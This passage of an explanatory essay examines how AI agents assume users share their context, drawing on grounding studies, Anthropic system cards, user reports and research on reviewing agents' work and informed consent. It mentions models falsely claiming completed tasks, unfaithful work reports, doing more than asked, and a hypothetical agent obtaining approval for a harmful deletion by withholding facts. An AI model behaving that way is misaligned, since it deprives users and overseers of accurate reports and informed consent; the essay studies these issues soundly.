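Ahuja and colleagues then gave two of the four players a set of stories that the other two had not read. A clue that alludes to one of these stories deliberately refers to something the other two haven't seen, so that only the partner understands it. When told which player shared the stories, the strongest models used them in their clues, and their share of overly obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%.

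In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had both read the stories, but in some games the researchers didn't tell them that the other player had read them too. The models could see the previous three rounds and might have inferred this from the other player's clues, but they almost never did. The researchers scored the models' reasoning from 0 to 1 for signs that they realised another player knew the stories. Gemini scored 0.96 when told and 0.05 when not, and GPT-5 scored 0.91 and 0.10.

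GPT-5 then largely stopped using the stories, alluding to them in 20% of its clues, down from 93%. Gemini still alluded to them in 83% of its clues. It used what was in its context, and its reasoning showed hardly any sign that it had considered who else had read the stories. This did no harm in the game, where one other player happened to know them, but the same habit could easily produce a message about option B.

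### Asking instead of guessing

Where inference falls short, people fall back on grounding. Several studies have counted how often language models do the same.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 emotional support sessions, 100 English lessons and 100 attempts to persuade someone to give to charity, all real conversations between people. Wherever the supporter, teacher or persuader had sent a message, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write that message instead. They then used GPT-4 to label both versions for three acts of grounding: questions to clarify what the other person meant, follow-up questions asking for more, and plain acknowledgements such as "I see".

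GPT-3.5's messages were 64% less likely than people's to contain a follow-up question, 83% less likely to contain an acknowledgement and 85% less likely to contain a clarifying question, an average drop of 77.5%. In the emotional support sessions, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%, and GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification. GPT-4's results in these sessions were similar.

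Results varied a lot around the average. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost exactly as often as the teachers did. The method also puts models at a disadvantage on acknowledgements, because it counted one only if the message did nothing else, and chat models rarely send a message that is just "I see". With a prompt designed to encourage grounding, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its support messages, more often than people did, but it still agreed poorly with them about when to ask.

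That study had no live users who could object. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real chats with OpenAI models from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn. Users clarified something in 6% of their turns, and the assistants did so in 2% of theirs. Users also asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants.

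The threefold gap in clarification is easy to misread because it compares assistants with their own users, who have a different role in the conversation. In a third collection, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the chatbots, compared with 3% with the human assistant. Part of this difference comes from the tasks, which differed somewhat between the two kinds of conversation.

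Problems also tended to continue from one turn to the next. In WildChat, 12% of user turns signalled a problem, rising to 30% when the turn before had signalled one. About one session in ten began with a user restating a request they had made within the previous half hour. The chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistant. A model that does not check what its user needs can therefore easily produce both long answers and unexplained references.

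Shaikh and colleagues used these logs to build a test of about 1,800 requests, some of which call for a question before an answer. Most of the leading models of early 2025 did poorly on it.

Grounding can also mean correcting the other person. If someone asks how old the king of France is, a cooperative listener points out that there isn't one. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested whether language models make such corrections, using questions about the positions of four German parties. They first asked directly whether a party held a certain view, to find out what the model knew. Then they asked loaded questions that assumed the wrong answer. For example, the far-right AfD supports permanent border controls within the EU, but one question asked whether voters resented the party's opposition to them.

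The models were GPT-4o and two small open ones, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model answered 882 loaded questions three times, and readers sorted the replies by whether the model rejected the false assumption, went along with it or gave an unclear answer. Asked the border question, Llama replied that many voters were angry about the AfD's opposition. When asked whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro, GPT-4o answered that the party had backed no such plan. Overall, Lachenmaier and colleagues found that the models had significant difficulty rejecting false beliefs. Each question contains the user's mistake, so the model has better evidence of what the user believes than an agent normally gets.

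Companies have since replaced nearly all the models in these three studies, so the exact rates are historical. Zhang's results suggest that the newest commercial models may be better at keeping track of who knows what. But it is easier for a model to respect a limit stated in the prompt than to notice, without a hint, that a user's request is ambiguous or is based on a mistake.

### Competing explanations

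Worden (2026) takes the most pessimistic view in *AI and World Models*, arguing that language models have no stable representation of common ground with anyone. He argues that a reliable AI system needs an explicit model of what it shares with its user, built with conventional software rather than a neural network, because nobody can give a manageable theory of how billions of connection weights produce an output. Without such a theory, a correct answer to one prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a slightly different one. His argument is theoretical, and he reports no experiments.

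The clue-giving game refutes Worden's claim if it means that models can make no use of common ground, because the stronger models did use shared stories once they knew who shared them. The word "stable" in the claim is easier to defend, since Gemma-4-31B's jump from 0 to 62 points after a change of layout is the kind of failure Worden describes. But GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 kept to the character's knowledge in both formats, with no separate software to help them. Success in a few formats doesn't guarantee success in others, but it is some evidence against the view that neural networks cannot do this at all.

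Language models' ability to tell what another person knows seems to be incomplete, at least in the models that researchers have tested with reminders or questions about nested beliefs. GPT-4o's judgments were worse than chance even after a reminder, and questions about nested beliefs have remained hard for newer models. Much of the evidence does fit a more hopeful explanation, that models have the ability but don't apply it unless something prompts them to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted behaviour almost perfectly when given its own earlier answer, and most of Zhang's open-weight models could describe the limits they then ignored.

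The third explanation is that the tests give models help that an agent in the middle of a task doesn't get. A story contains everything needed to work out who knows what, and the question names the person and asks about their belief. GPT-5 was tested in three of the experiments, and its results fit this explanation well. It was almost perfect on the violin story, which asks outright where the girl will look. It got 64% right on the SimpleToM questions about behaviour, where it had to consider the character's ignorance without being prompted to. In the clue-giving game, where it had to infer what another player had read, its awareness score was 0.10. The scores measure different things, so the drop has no exact size, but a high score on the first test did not predict a high score on the last.

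The second and third explanations are compatible, and they lead to a testable prediction. If missing information were the whole problem, giving an agent a running record of what had appeared on the user's screen should eliminate references to things the user hasn't seen. This would probably not be enough for Zhang's open-weight models, which mostly ignored a comparable record. It might help a lot for models like GPT-6 Sol, which respected the record almost every time.

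## How the failure appears in the messages agents write

When an agent doesn't allow for what its user has missed, its messages usually go wrong in one of a few recognisable ways. The examples here are invented and come from a single task. The owner of an online shop asks an agent to merge two overlapping customer lists into one without duplicates. The agent works for an hour while the owner packs parcels, then reports back.

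### Forms within a message

The most obvious form is a reference to a tool output or to the agent's reasoning that the user never saw. For example, the agent writes, "The mismatch from earlier turned out to be harmless," referring to a tool output that listed 212 customers whose postcodes differed between the two lists. The owner never saw that output, so she can't tell what failed to match or whether it was harmless. Small words are often a sign of this problem. "Earlier", "again", "still" and "the same" imply a previous occasion, and "the" before something new implies that the reader already knows about it.

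Agents also invent labels as they work and then use them in messages. If an agent writes "Bucket C still needs a decision," the owner can see that she doesn't know the label and ask about it. A label made of ordinary words is more dangerous because she can misunderstand it without any reason to suspect that she has. Suppose the agent removed the accents from customers' names in one file and has thought of that file as "the clean list" ever since. If it reports that the clean list is ready, the owner will take "clean" to mean free of errors, and she may send her newsletter to everyone on it.

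The names of files, commits and flags cause a different problem, as in the message "Fixed in a41f9c2. Rerun merge.py with --keep-latest." A commit is a saved set of changes, identified by a string of letters and digits, and a flag is an option typed after a command. The owner could look these names up, which she could not do with Bucket C, but she would not learn from the message what the flag does to her data. She needs to know only that when the lists have different addresses for the same customer, the flag keeps the newer address and deletes the older one. The same message would be adequate for a programmer who runs the script every day.

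Sometimes the whole final message continues the agent's train of thought. An agent working on a user's customer records might end with, "That fixed the last of them, so the postcode check passes now too." This answers the question the agent had spent the last five minutes on, which was why the postcode check kept failing. The user asked a different question an hour ago, and she still doesn't know whether she has one customer list or two. Replacing "them" with "the faulty postcodes" would make the sentence clearer but still wouldn't answer her question.

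The failure is hardest to spot when an agent states a conclusion but leaves its premises out of the message. "It's safe to delete the old lists" uses no unfamiliar words and mentions nothing the reader hasn't seen. But the agent reached this conclusion partly by assuming that nobody had placed an order since it started. The owner, who has been packing parcels, knows of three new orders and would have objected at once if the agent had mentioned the assumption. In a real case of this kind, Claude Opus 4.8 built an unneeded module because of a misread instruction.

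### Comments, change descriptions and documents

Some of what an agent writes outlasts the conversation, such as code comments, which are notes for other programmers, and pull requests, which describe proposed changes for reviewers. The readers may never have seen the chat, and may not know there was one. If the shop's agent leaves the comment "Now matches on e-mail instead of name, as discussed", the next programmer won't know who discussed it or when "now" was. "Matches on e-mail because two customers can share a name" gives the reason without referring to the conversation.

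In online discussions of Claude Opus 5, one programmer reported finding code comments that cited a numbered section of the agent's private notes, a file that never became part of the shared project. Another complained of comments explaining that a parameter was there because an older way of deriving its value no longer worked. That programmer thought the explanation belonged in the record of changes, since someone reading the current code has no older version in mind. A third found the agent's change descriptions worthless unless the request included an instruction to assume a reader with no knowledge of the code. With that instruction, the descriptions needed only a little trimming.

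The problem also occurs outside code. One user reported that Claude put its working notes into spreadsheets, and gave an example of how this could go wrong. Suppose a manager tells the agent that the company can't do without a certain supplier and is negotiating a lower price. The agent may record this next to the supplier's current price, and someone may then send the sheet to the supplier. Strictly, this is a leak, like those of Zhang's role-playing models, rather than an unseen reference, because the supplier would understand the note.

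Comments also affect the agent's later work. One programmer had built part of a hobby app over a couple of weekends with Opus 5 and Fable. After about 30 commits, the agent began telling its subagents to copy the project's existing style of long comments, which it had introduced itself. By then there were almost three lines of comment for each line of code, and the programmer used a day's token allowance cutting them back. Another user noticed that vague terms coined in a plan spread into the code, where they replaced the names the project already used. An agent that reads those files in a later session has no reason to doubt that the invented terms are established names.

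Some users defended long comments by suggesting that the agent is leaving notes for its future sessions, which start without any memory of the work, and one pointed out that most projects explain too little to newcomers. These are fair reasons to write comments that explain what code is for, but not to refer to a file outside the project, which a new session on another computer couldn't open either.

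The examples in these discussions show that these forms of the failure occur in real work, but not how often. People who post about a tool are often the ones it has annoyed, and nobody counted how many good comments the same agents had written. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of comments and pull requests chosen without regard to whether anyone had complained.

### Anthropic's observations of Claude Mythos Preview

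The same faults appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The card reports Anthropic's tests of the model, which the company then released only to selected partners for defensive security work. Because the public could not try the model, Anthropic added an experimental section of impressions from its staff.

Mythos Preview sometimes wrote in a dense, terse style that assumed the reader shared its context. Its notes in code and pull requests tended to refer to details that a reader wouldn't have. These observations come from programming work, mostly within Anthropic, with some evaluation by outsiders. Anthropic found that prompting could steer this behaviour, but it didn't give the prompts or measure how much they helped.

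Staff also found the model most useful when they gave it a task lasting many hours and left it alone. When they worked alongside it, the benefits were less clear, and some found it too slow. The model was therefore most useful when its users saw the least of its work and depended most on what it wrote at the end.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to discussions about it in the company's internal chat channels and asked it to characterise its own behaviour. According to Anthropic's summary of the answers, the model writes densely by default, using shorthand and mentioning context that it assumes the user knows and remembers. Some staff liked this because it was quick to read and felt like working with a very capable peer, but others had trouble unpacking it. One instance wrote, "I'm modelling a reader who already knows what I know, and that's frequently nobody." It said that it could usually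 fix the problem when someone pointed it out, but that the default kept returning. A second instance wrote that Mythos Preview seemed to have a richer model of its own mind than its predecessors had, and "a thinner model of yours". Another described itself as a sharp collaborator with "a compression habit".

The diagnosis is almost a definition of the curse of knowledge, but it is weak evidence of what goes on inside the model. Mythos Preview had just read its colleagues' complaints and could have summarized them well without any insight into its own workings. Different instances gave consistent answers, but that would be expected if they had read the same complaints. Anthropic warns that the model tends to tell overly neat stories and that the patterns may be less consistent than they sound. It asks readers to treat its entire section as illustrative, since even confident statements in it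 might not hold in another setting.

The staff's own observations are more reliable, because they concern text that people had tried to read. If the model really could fix the problem on request, that supports the explanation that models can consider a reader's knowledge but often don't unless asked.

### Instructions to subagents

An agent that delegates part of its task can easily assume the subagent shares its context. But the subagent knows little about the task beyond the instructions the agent has written.

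Staff at Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes explained trivial things to its subagents at length, apparently underestimating their intelligence, while also leaving out context they needed. Some staff called its tone "disrespectful" because its commands could seem dismissive or like shouting. Anthropic suggested that curt commands may simply be an efficient way to instruct a subagent. That might explain the tone, but leaving out necessary context isn't efficient.

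In the shop, an agent writing such a brief might explain that a CSV file contains values separated by commas, tell the subagent to read EVERY line, and then ask it to repair the remaining postcodes "the same way as the first batch". No current model needs the explanation of CSV files, but the subagent has no information about how the first batch was repaired. Changing the brief's length would not by itself fix that.

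The system card describes a real case in which Mythos Preview, while debugging a faulty system of several agents, remarked on the urgency of its own messages. It had written that "researcher-1 died" and that others "might die the same way", and it thought that one such warning, to an agent called researcher-5, had probably set off the behaviour it was investigating. Anthropic presents this as an example of the model noticing and adjusting its tone. But an agent that didn't know how researcher-1 failed also couldn't tell what "the same way" meant, unless the rest of the message explained it.

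Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells users to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how their organisation works. It suggests showing a prompt to a colleague who has little context for the task, because if the colleague is confused, Claude will be too. This advice would apply equally well to a model writing for its subagents.

A bad brief may do more harm than a bad report. The shop owner can ask what Bucket C is, but a subagent that doesn't understand its instructions may guess. The main agent then receives a finished result, possibly with no sign of the guess. One user of Opus 5 concluded that subagents generally know too little to make judgment calls, and recommended giving them only mechanical work or having the main agent check their work.

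### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5

In June 2026, two months after the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic described the problem again in its developer guide for Claude Fable 5. It warned that in long conversations with many tool calls, the model can write text that is hard to follow because of dense shorthand with chains of arrows, deep technical detail, overly technical phrasing and "references to thinking the user never saw". In the shop's case, an arrow chain might read "dup e-mail → skip → count off by 3".

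The guide then suggests an instruction to counter these habits and other forms of the failure. It tells the model not to use labels it made up earlier, to explain each file, commit and flag in plain language, and not to write the final message as a continuation of its working thread. Developers rarely write instructions against faults they have never seen, so this is reasonable evidence that Fable 5 had all of these faults at least sometimes. Anthropic wrote only that the model "can" produce such text and didn't say how often.

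The same guide also mentions the reverse error, explaining too much. Without instructions, Fable 5 can write comments that narrate what the next line of code does, and it can survey options it won't pursue. As in the briefs to subagents, the same model can explain too much or too little. Anthropic also found that the reasoning text of Mythos 5, which shares this guide with Fable 5, was somewhat denser and had more jargon than that of earlier models, which may be one source of the habit of explaining too little.

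Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the corresponding guide for the next Opus model, warns that the model writes long replies, readily announces what it is about to do, and often writes longer files than earlier models did. It doesn't mention assumed context. Lowering the model's effort setting reduces its thinking but doesn't reliably shorten its answers. Opus 5 also reports corrections to its earlier statements more often than its predecessors did. This can be a minor case of the same failure, because a correction presupposes that the reader took in the original statement, and a user who was away may learn of a mistaken claim only when the model withdraws it.

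Users also complained about length, but for many the main problem was understanding the messages. One described sentences about "the" something, where the term after "the" had never come up before and turned out to be a new name for something the project had already named. The user attributed this to the model having no concept of what context the user had and assuming it was the same as its own.

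Another user said that Opus 5 would bring something up as though the two of them had discussed it. When challenged, it usually recognised the mistake, but sometimes it insisted the discussion had happened. The user thought this happened near the limit of a very long chat. Others in the same exchange suspected that the model was mistaking a discussion in its own reasoning, or with a subagent, for one with the user. That is plausible because the model receives all of these as one stream of text, but nobody could check because the reasoning was mostly hidden from them.

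Many of the other complaints about Opus 5 and Fable 5 concern metaphor, a separate fault that can be just as tiring. In one published example, Fable 5 wrote that the disk would not lie, meaning that the saved file was more up to date than the text in the prompt. A reader can work this out with some effort, without knowing the history. The two faults can be hard to tell apart. When Opus mentioned "rotation slabs" while discussing a program's logs, the user couldn't tell what the phrase meant. It might have been a figure of speech, a label from the model's reasoning or a mistake. The user switched to another model without asking.

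These users disagreed about whether instructions helped. One said that asking for a layman's explanation usually produced a readable answer. Others said they had put style rules into every file and setting the product offered, but the model ignored them or reverted to its old style within a few turns. Prompting may therefore not steer later models as well as Anthropic found it steered Mythos Preview.

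### Claude Fable 5.1 and later models

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, writes noticeably differently from Fable 5. According to Anthropic, it uses few stock phrases and little unexplained jargon, though its prose is sometimes denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Less unexplained jargon should mean fewer puzzling labels, but the model may still assume as much about what the reader has seen. "That fixed the last of them" contains no jargon, but it is unclear to a reader who doesn't know what "that" and "them" refer to.

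Early reactions were mostly favourable. Katie Parrott, a writer at the technology publication Every, had felt "burned" by two earlier Claude models and liked this one's style. However, she seldom gives a model long unattended tasks, where the failure matters most. Some programmers were relieved, but at least one suspected that Anthropic had suppressed the most familiar phrases without making the writing less dense.

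Anthropic also describes a fault in Fable 5.1 that is similar to final messages that continue a train of thought. The model writes fewer updates during long tasks than Fable 5 did. Users may receive no updates for minutes at a time, and then a final message that covers only the last step. Both tendencies grow stronger at higher effort settings and over longer series of tool calls, so users may be told least about the most complicated work. In the shop example, the owner would learn that the postcode check had passed but nothing about the merge.

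Developers' instructions may be part of the cause. Some earlier models talked so much while they worked that developers told them to save all findings for the final response. Anthropic advises developers to remove any such instruction before adding new ones. If they leave it in, they are telling an already quiet model to say even less while it works, and users have to rely on the final message for the whole explanation.

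Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, adds little on this subject. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, which makes its reports more honest but not necessarily easier to follow. The card has no section on writing style and no equivalent of the staff impressions of Mythos Preview. The only evidence that the writing improved is therefore the company's description in its guide and the opinions of users.

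There is even less evidence about newer models. Anthropic's overview of its prompting advice lists final reports and progress updates among the topics in its Fable 5.2 guide, and progress updates among those in its Opus 5.5 guide. Fable 5.2 sometimes writes few updates during a long run of tool calls, and it may start a task without saying what it will do. Anthropic writes that its latest models in general may skip detailed summaries unless the developer asks for them. The overview doesn't mention unseen references or invented labels for either model. That could mean the problem has become less common, but an overview that gives each model a line or two would probably leave it out anyway.

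Nearly all of this evidence is about Claude. Several people who gave up on Opus 5 had moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since replaced by newer models, and said its explanations were clear the first time. Another user of OpenAI's coding agent did not find it concise. Those who switched were unhappy with Claude and rarely compared the two models on the same task, so their preference is only weak evidence of a real difference.

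The amount of documentation is also a poor guide to which models have the problem most. Anthropic publishes prompting advice for individual models and names the habits that developers may need to correct. A company whose models behaved the same way but which published no such advice would have left much less of a record. A fair comparison would require giving agents from several companies the same long tasks and showing their reports to readers who had seen none of the work.

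## Effects on review of an agent's work and on informed consent

Someone who reviews an agent's work from its report can check only what the report lets them identify. A user who was away, or a colleague who never saw the chat, may have only that report as a guide to an hour of work. If it refers to things they haven't seen, they may be unable to find a claim or its evidence, notice what the agent left out, or decide whether to look further.

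Suppose the shop owner's agent reports, "The mismatch from earlier turned out to be harmless, so it's safe to delete the old lists." The owner can't tell what the agent means by "harmless". It could mean that the postcodes agree after all, or that the wrong ones belong to people who no longer buy anything, and she would need to check each claim differently. She also needs the list of mismatched postcodes as evidence, but the report doesn't name the file, so she would have to search the whole session for it.

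The omission is harder to deal with. She knows about the three new orders that make deleting the lists unsafe, but she can't use that knowledge because she doesn't know that the agent's conclusion depends on there being no new orders. Whether she looks further depends on how the message strikes her, and since it sounds finished and contains no strange words, she may well delete the lists.

This argument about how review works shows how the harm could arise, but not how often it does. The available evidence concerns how hard people find it to verify agents' work, how closely they follow that work, and how many errors they catch.

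### Engineers' difficulty in verifying work

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that several engineers felt the bottleneck had moved from the model to their own ability to verify its work and steer agents. The model's mistakes had become subtler and took longer to check. It occasionally did more than it was asked to do, or changed how existing code behaved in ways that weren't obvious. Anthropic added that the model's writing style could make its work harder to understand.

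Anthropic didn't measure how much the writing contributed, and subtle mistakes could have made verification the bottleneck even if every report had been clear.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, suggests that the difficulty is common. More than half (55%) found it difficult to review large changes or changes across several files, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Most (69%) said that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. The respondents were volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had answered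 too fast, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

### How closely users follow agents

A user who watches an agent work has glimpsed some of what it later refers to. In the sessions described in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), programmers watched the agent work on 84% of their prompts. They read its explanations or the changed lines after 75% of its responses. For 23% of prompts, they checked the work only by watching.

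Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, heard a different account from 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. These developers rarely watched their agents, which the researchers suspect was partly because the tasks were small and finished quickly. To save time when reviewing the results afterwards, some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, while others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary. One said a glance at the summary showed him that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". That check can show whether the agent's account is consistent, but not whether it omits a false assumption.

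The two studies don't establish a trend, since one observed people at work and the other asked them about their habits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports usage data from Claude Code on a much larger scale. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

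Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic interprets the higher rate among experienced users as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but users can interrupt only over problems they can see.

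When customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. People therefore seem to be less involved in the tasks where the final report needs to explain the most.

### Experiments on catching errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. Participants could read the code and all the requirements, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

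In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to verify the work than run the required checks. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two other defects without a targeted test.

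In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate a customer's balance, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed cases. They also spent less time on those tasks, averaging 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect.

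These participants had access to all the facts, so their errors were not caused by references to things they hadn't seen. The results show how often people miss a problem even under these conditions. They also suggest how a good report could help. If the report had said "I have not handled refunds", the reader would have known exactly what to test. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't try this, but another group tested something similar.

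*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task of the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Participants could inspect the agent's steps, but they found the record long and repetitive.

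In the second study, participants used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether finished answers were correct: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a list of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
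| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the steps but not a poor decision within one. But the differences between the summaries are only suggestive, because each kind of summary came with its own set of questions, and some sets may have been easier. Each set also had only two questions with wrong answers.

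The third study built the list of requirements and assumptions into a full interface and compared it with the original interface. Participants caught errors faster with the new one, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but their overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident on average with the new interface (4.8 out of 7) than with the original (3.6). The list relied on the agent's own account, so it could show a green tick beside a requirement the agent had not met. A clearer report can therefore make readers more confident in a wrong answer, and so can training that makes wrong answers more convincing to the people who rate them.

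These experiments measured how often reviewers miss defects and overlook assumptions in long records. None compared two versions of the same report, one that referred to things reviewers hadn't seen and one that didn't. It is still unknown how many more errors reviewers miss because of such references.

### Whether tests make the report unimportant

Automatic tests may make a clear report unnecessary when the work is a small, precisely specified function. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues made a strong case that nobody has to look at the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the designer wants.

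In the programming experiment, the supplied checks missed every silent defect, and one participant admitted, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Tests that the agent writes itself can share its mistaken assumptions. An agent that believes nobody has placed an order since it started will test the merged customer list for duplicates but not for missing orders. Its report that all tests pass will be true, but the owner can't interpret it without knowing what the tests covered.

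Tests also can't show whether the user wants the result. They can show that the agent deleted the old lists, but not whether the owner would have chosen to keep them.

Automatic checks are better suited to catching a different failure, in which an agent reports work it never did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) treats a report as accurate if the work records support it. "The mismatch from earlier turned out to be harmless" could pass that test and still be useless to an owner who doesn't know which mismatch the agent means.

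### Whether users can simply ask

Users can usually ask what an unclear message means, and code reviewers already ask a lot. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Unclear explanations might be one reason, but lower-quality code or more suspicious reviewers might also explain the difference.

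Readers can't ask about gaps they haven't noticed, such as the owner's new orders. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar, who does technical work at the company, points out that people working in an unfamiliar part of a project may not know what to ask. He finds that reading the changed lines gives him only a light understanding, because much of a program's behaviour depends on existing code. He therefore has Claude write an explanation of the change and a quiz on it, and he adds the change to the project only after he gets a perfect score.

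The quiz helps because Shihipar doesn't have to think of the questions himself. But the agent is unlikely to write a question about an assumption it never identified as doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which some programmers checked a model's code only by asking the model to explain it. Such explanations can be wrong, even about code the model has just written.

### What informed consent requires

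Review usually comes after the work, when the user may still be able to undo it, but consent has to come first. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp discuss several elements of valid consent that apply to agents. The person asking for permission must disclose the facts that matter to the decision, and the person deciding must understand them. The decision must also be voluntary, meaning that nobody else controls it through pressure or manipulation. Finally, the person must authorise the action by intentionally giving permission for it, not just go along with it.

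Disclosure is meant to let people decide for themselves, so they need to understand what they are told. A surgeon might warn a patient about "iatrogenic perforation". If she doesn't know this means the surgeon could accidentally make a hole in her bowel, she can't weigh the risk. She needs to understand the facts that are important to her decision, but not everything about the operation, since hardly anyone could consent to anything by that standard. She can leave the choice of stitches, for example, to the surgeon.

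Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish autonomous authorisation from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a hospital form. A person can sign the form without understanding what they are permitting. Clicking "Allow" in a coding agent similarly meets the harness's requirement for running a command, but doesn't show what the user understood.

The theory was developed for patients and research participants, so applying it to agents is an argument by analogy. Most commands have much lower stakes than surgery. The analogy is strongest when an action is hard to undo or affects other people.

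### Permission to delete "the stale table"

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy up a company's database. The agent finds two tables of customer addresses and sees that nobody has added to one of them since 2024. In its reasoning, it starts calling this one "the stale table". It then opens a settings file and finds that the invoicing service still reads from the table every night. Forty minutes later, it asks, "OK to delete the stale table?" and the programmer says yes.

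She has agreed to let the agent delete a table that nobody uses, because that is what "stale" suggests to her. She may even be thinking of a different table, perhaps one she made for a test last week. She has not agreed to stop the company's invoices, since the request didn't disclose that risk and she couldn't understand or authorise it. She said yes deliberately and without pressure, but to a different question from the one she should have been asked.

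If she had seen the exact command, "DROP TABLE customer_addresses_2024", she would have known which table the agent meant, but not that anything depended on it. The agent could instead have written: "May I delete customer_addresses_2024? Nobody has added to it since 2024, but the invoicing service reads from it every night, so invoices will fail until we switch that service to the new table."

Her consent was uninformed whether the agent forgot the settings file or assumed she knew about the invoices. If it had withheld this information to get her approval, that would be manipulation, and her decision would not have been fully voluntary either. A colleague might reasonably call her careless for not asking whether anything still used the table, but that doesn't mean she agreed to the outage.

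The user doesn't have to approve every step to give valid consent. She could have said at the start, "Delete whatever you think we don't need. I have backups." She would then have knowingly left the judgement to the agent and accepted the risk of some mistakes. Giving one broad permission that she understands can be better consent than approving 50 specific steps without understanding them.

### Habitual approval and missing facts

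People often approve requests without reading them. Older versions of Android listed the permissions an app wanted before the user installed it. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. In the online group, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what certain permissions meant, so reading the requests would often not have been enough to understand them.

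Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

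Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose might be more careful. Still, the prompt contained the evidence of danger, so the test measured whether the testers were paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%). This may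 be because they used agents more, although the difference remained after adjusting for use.

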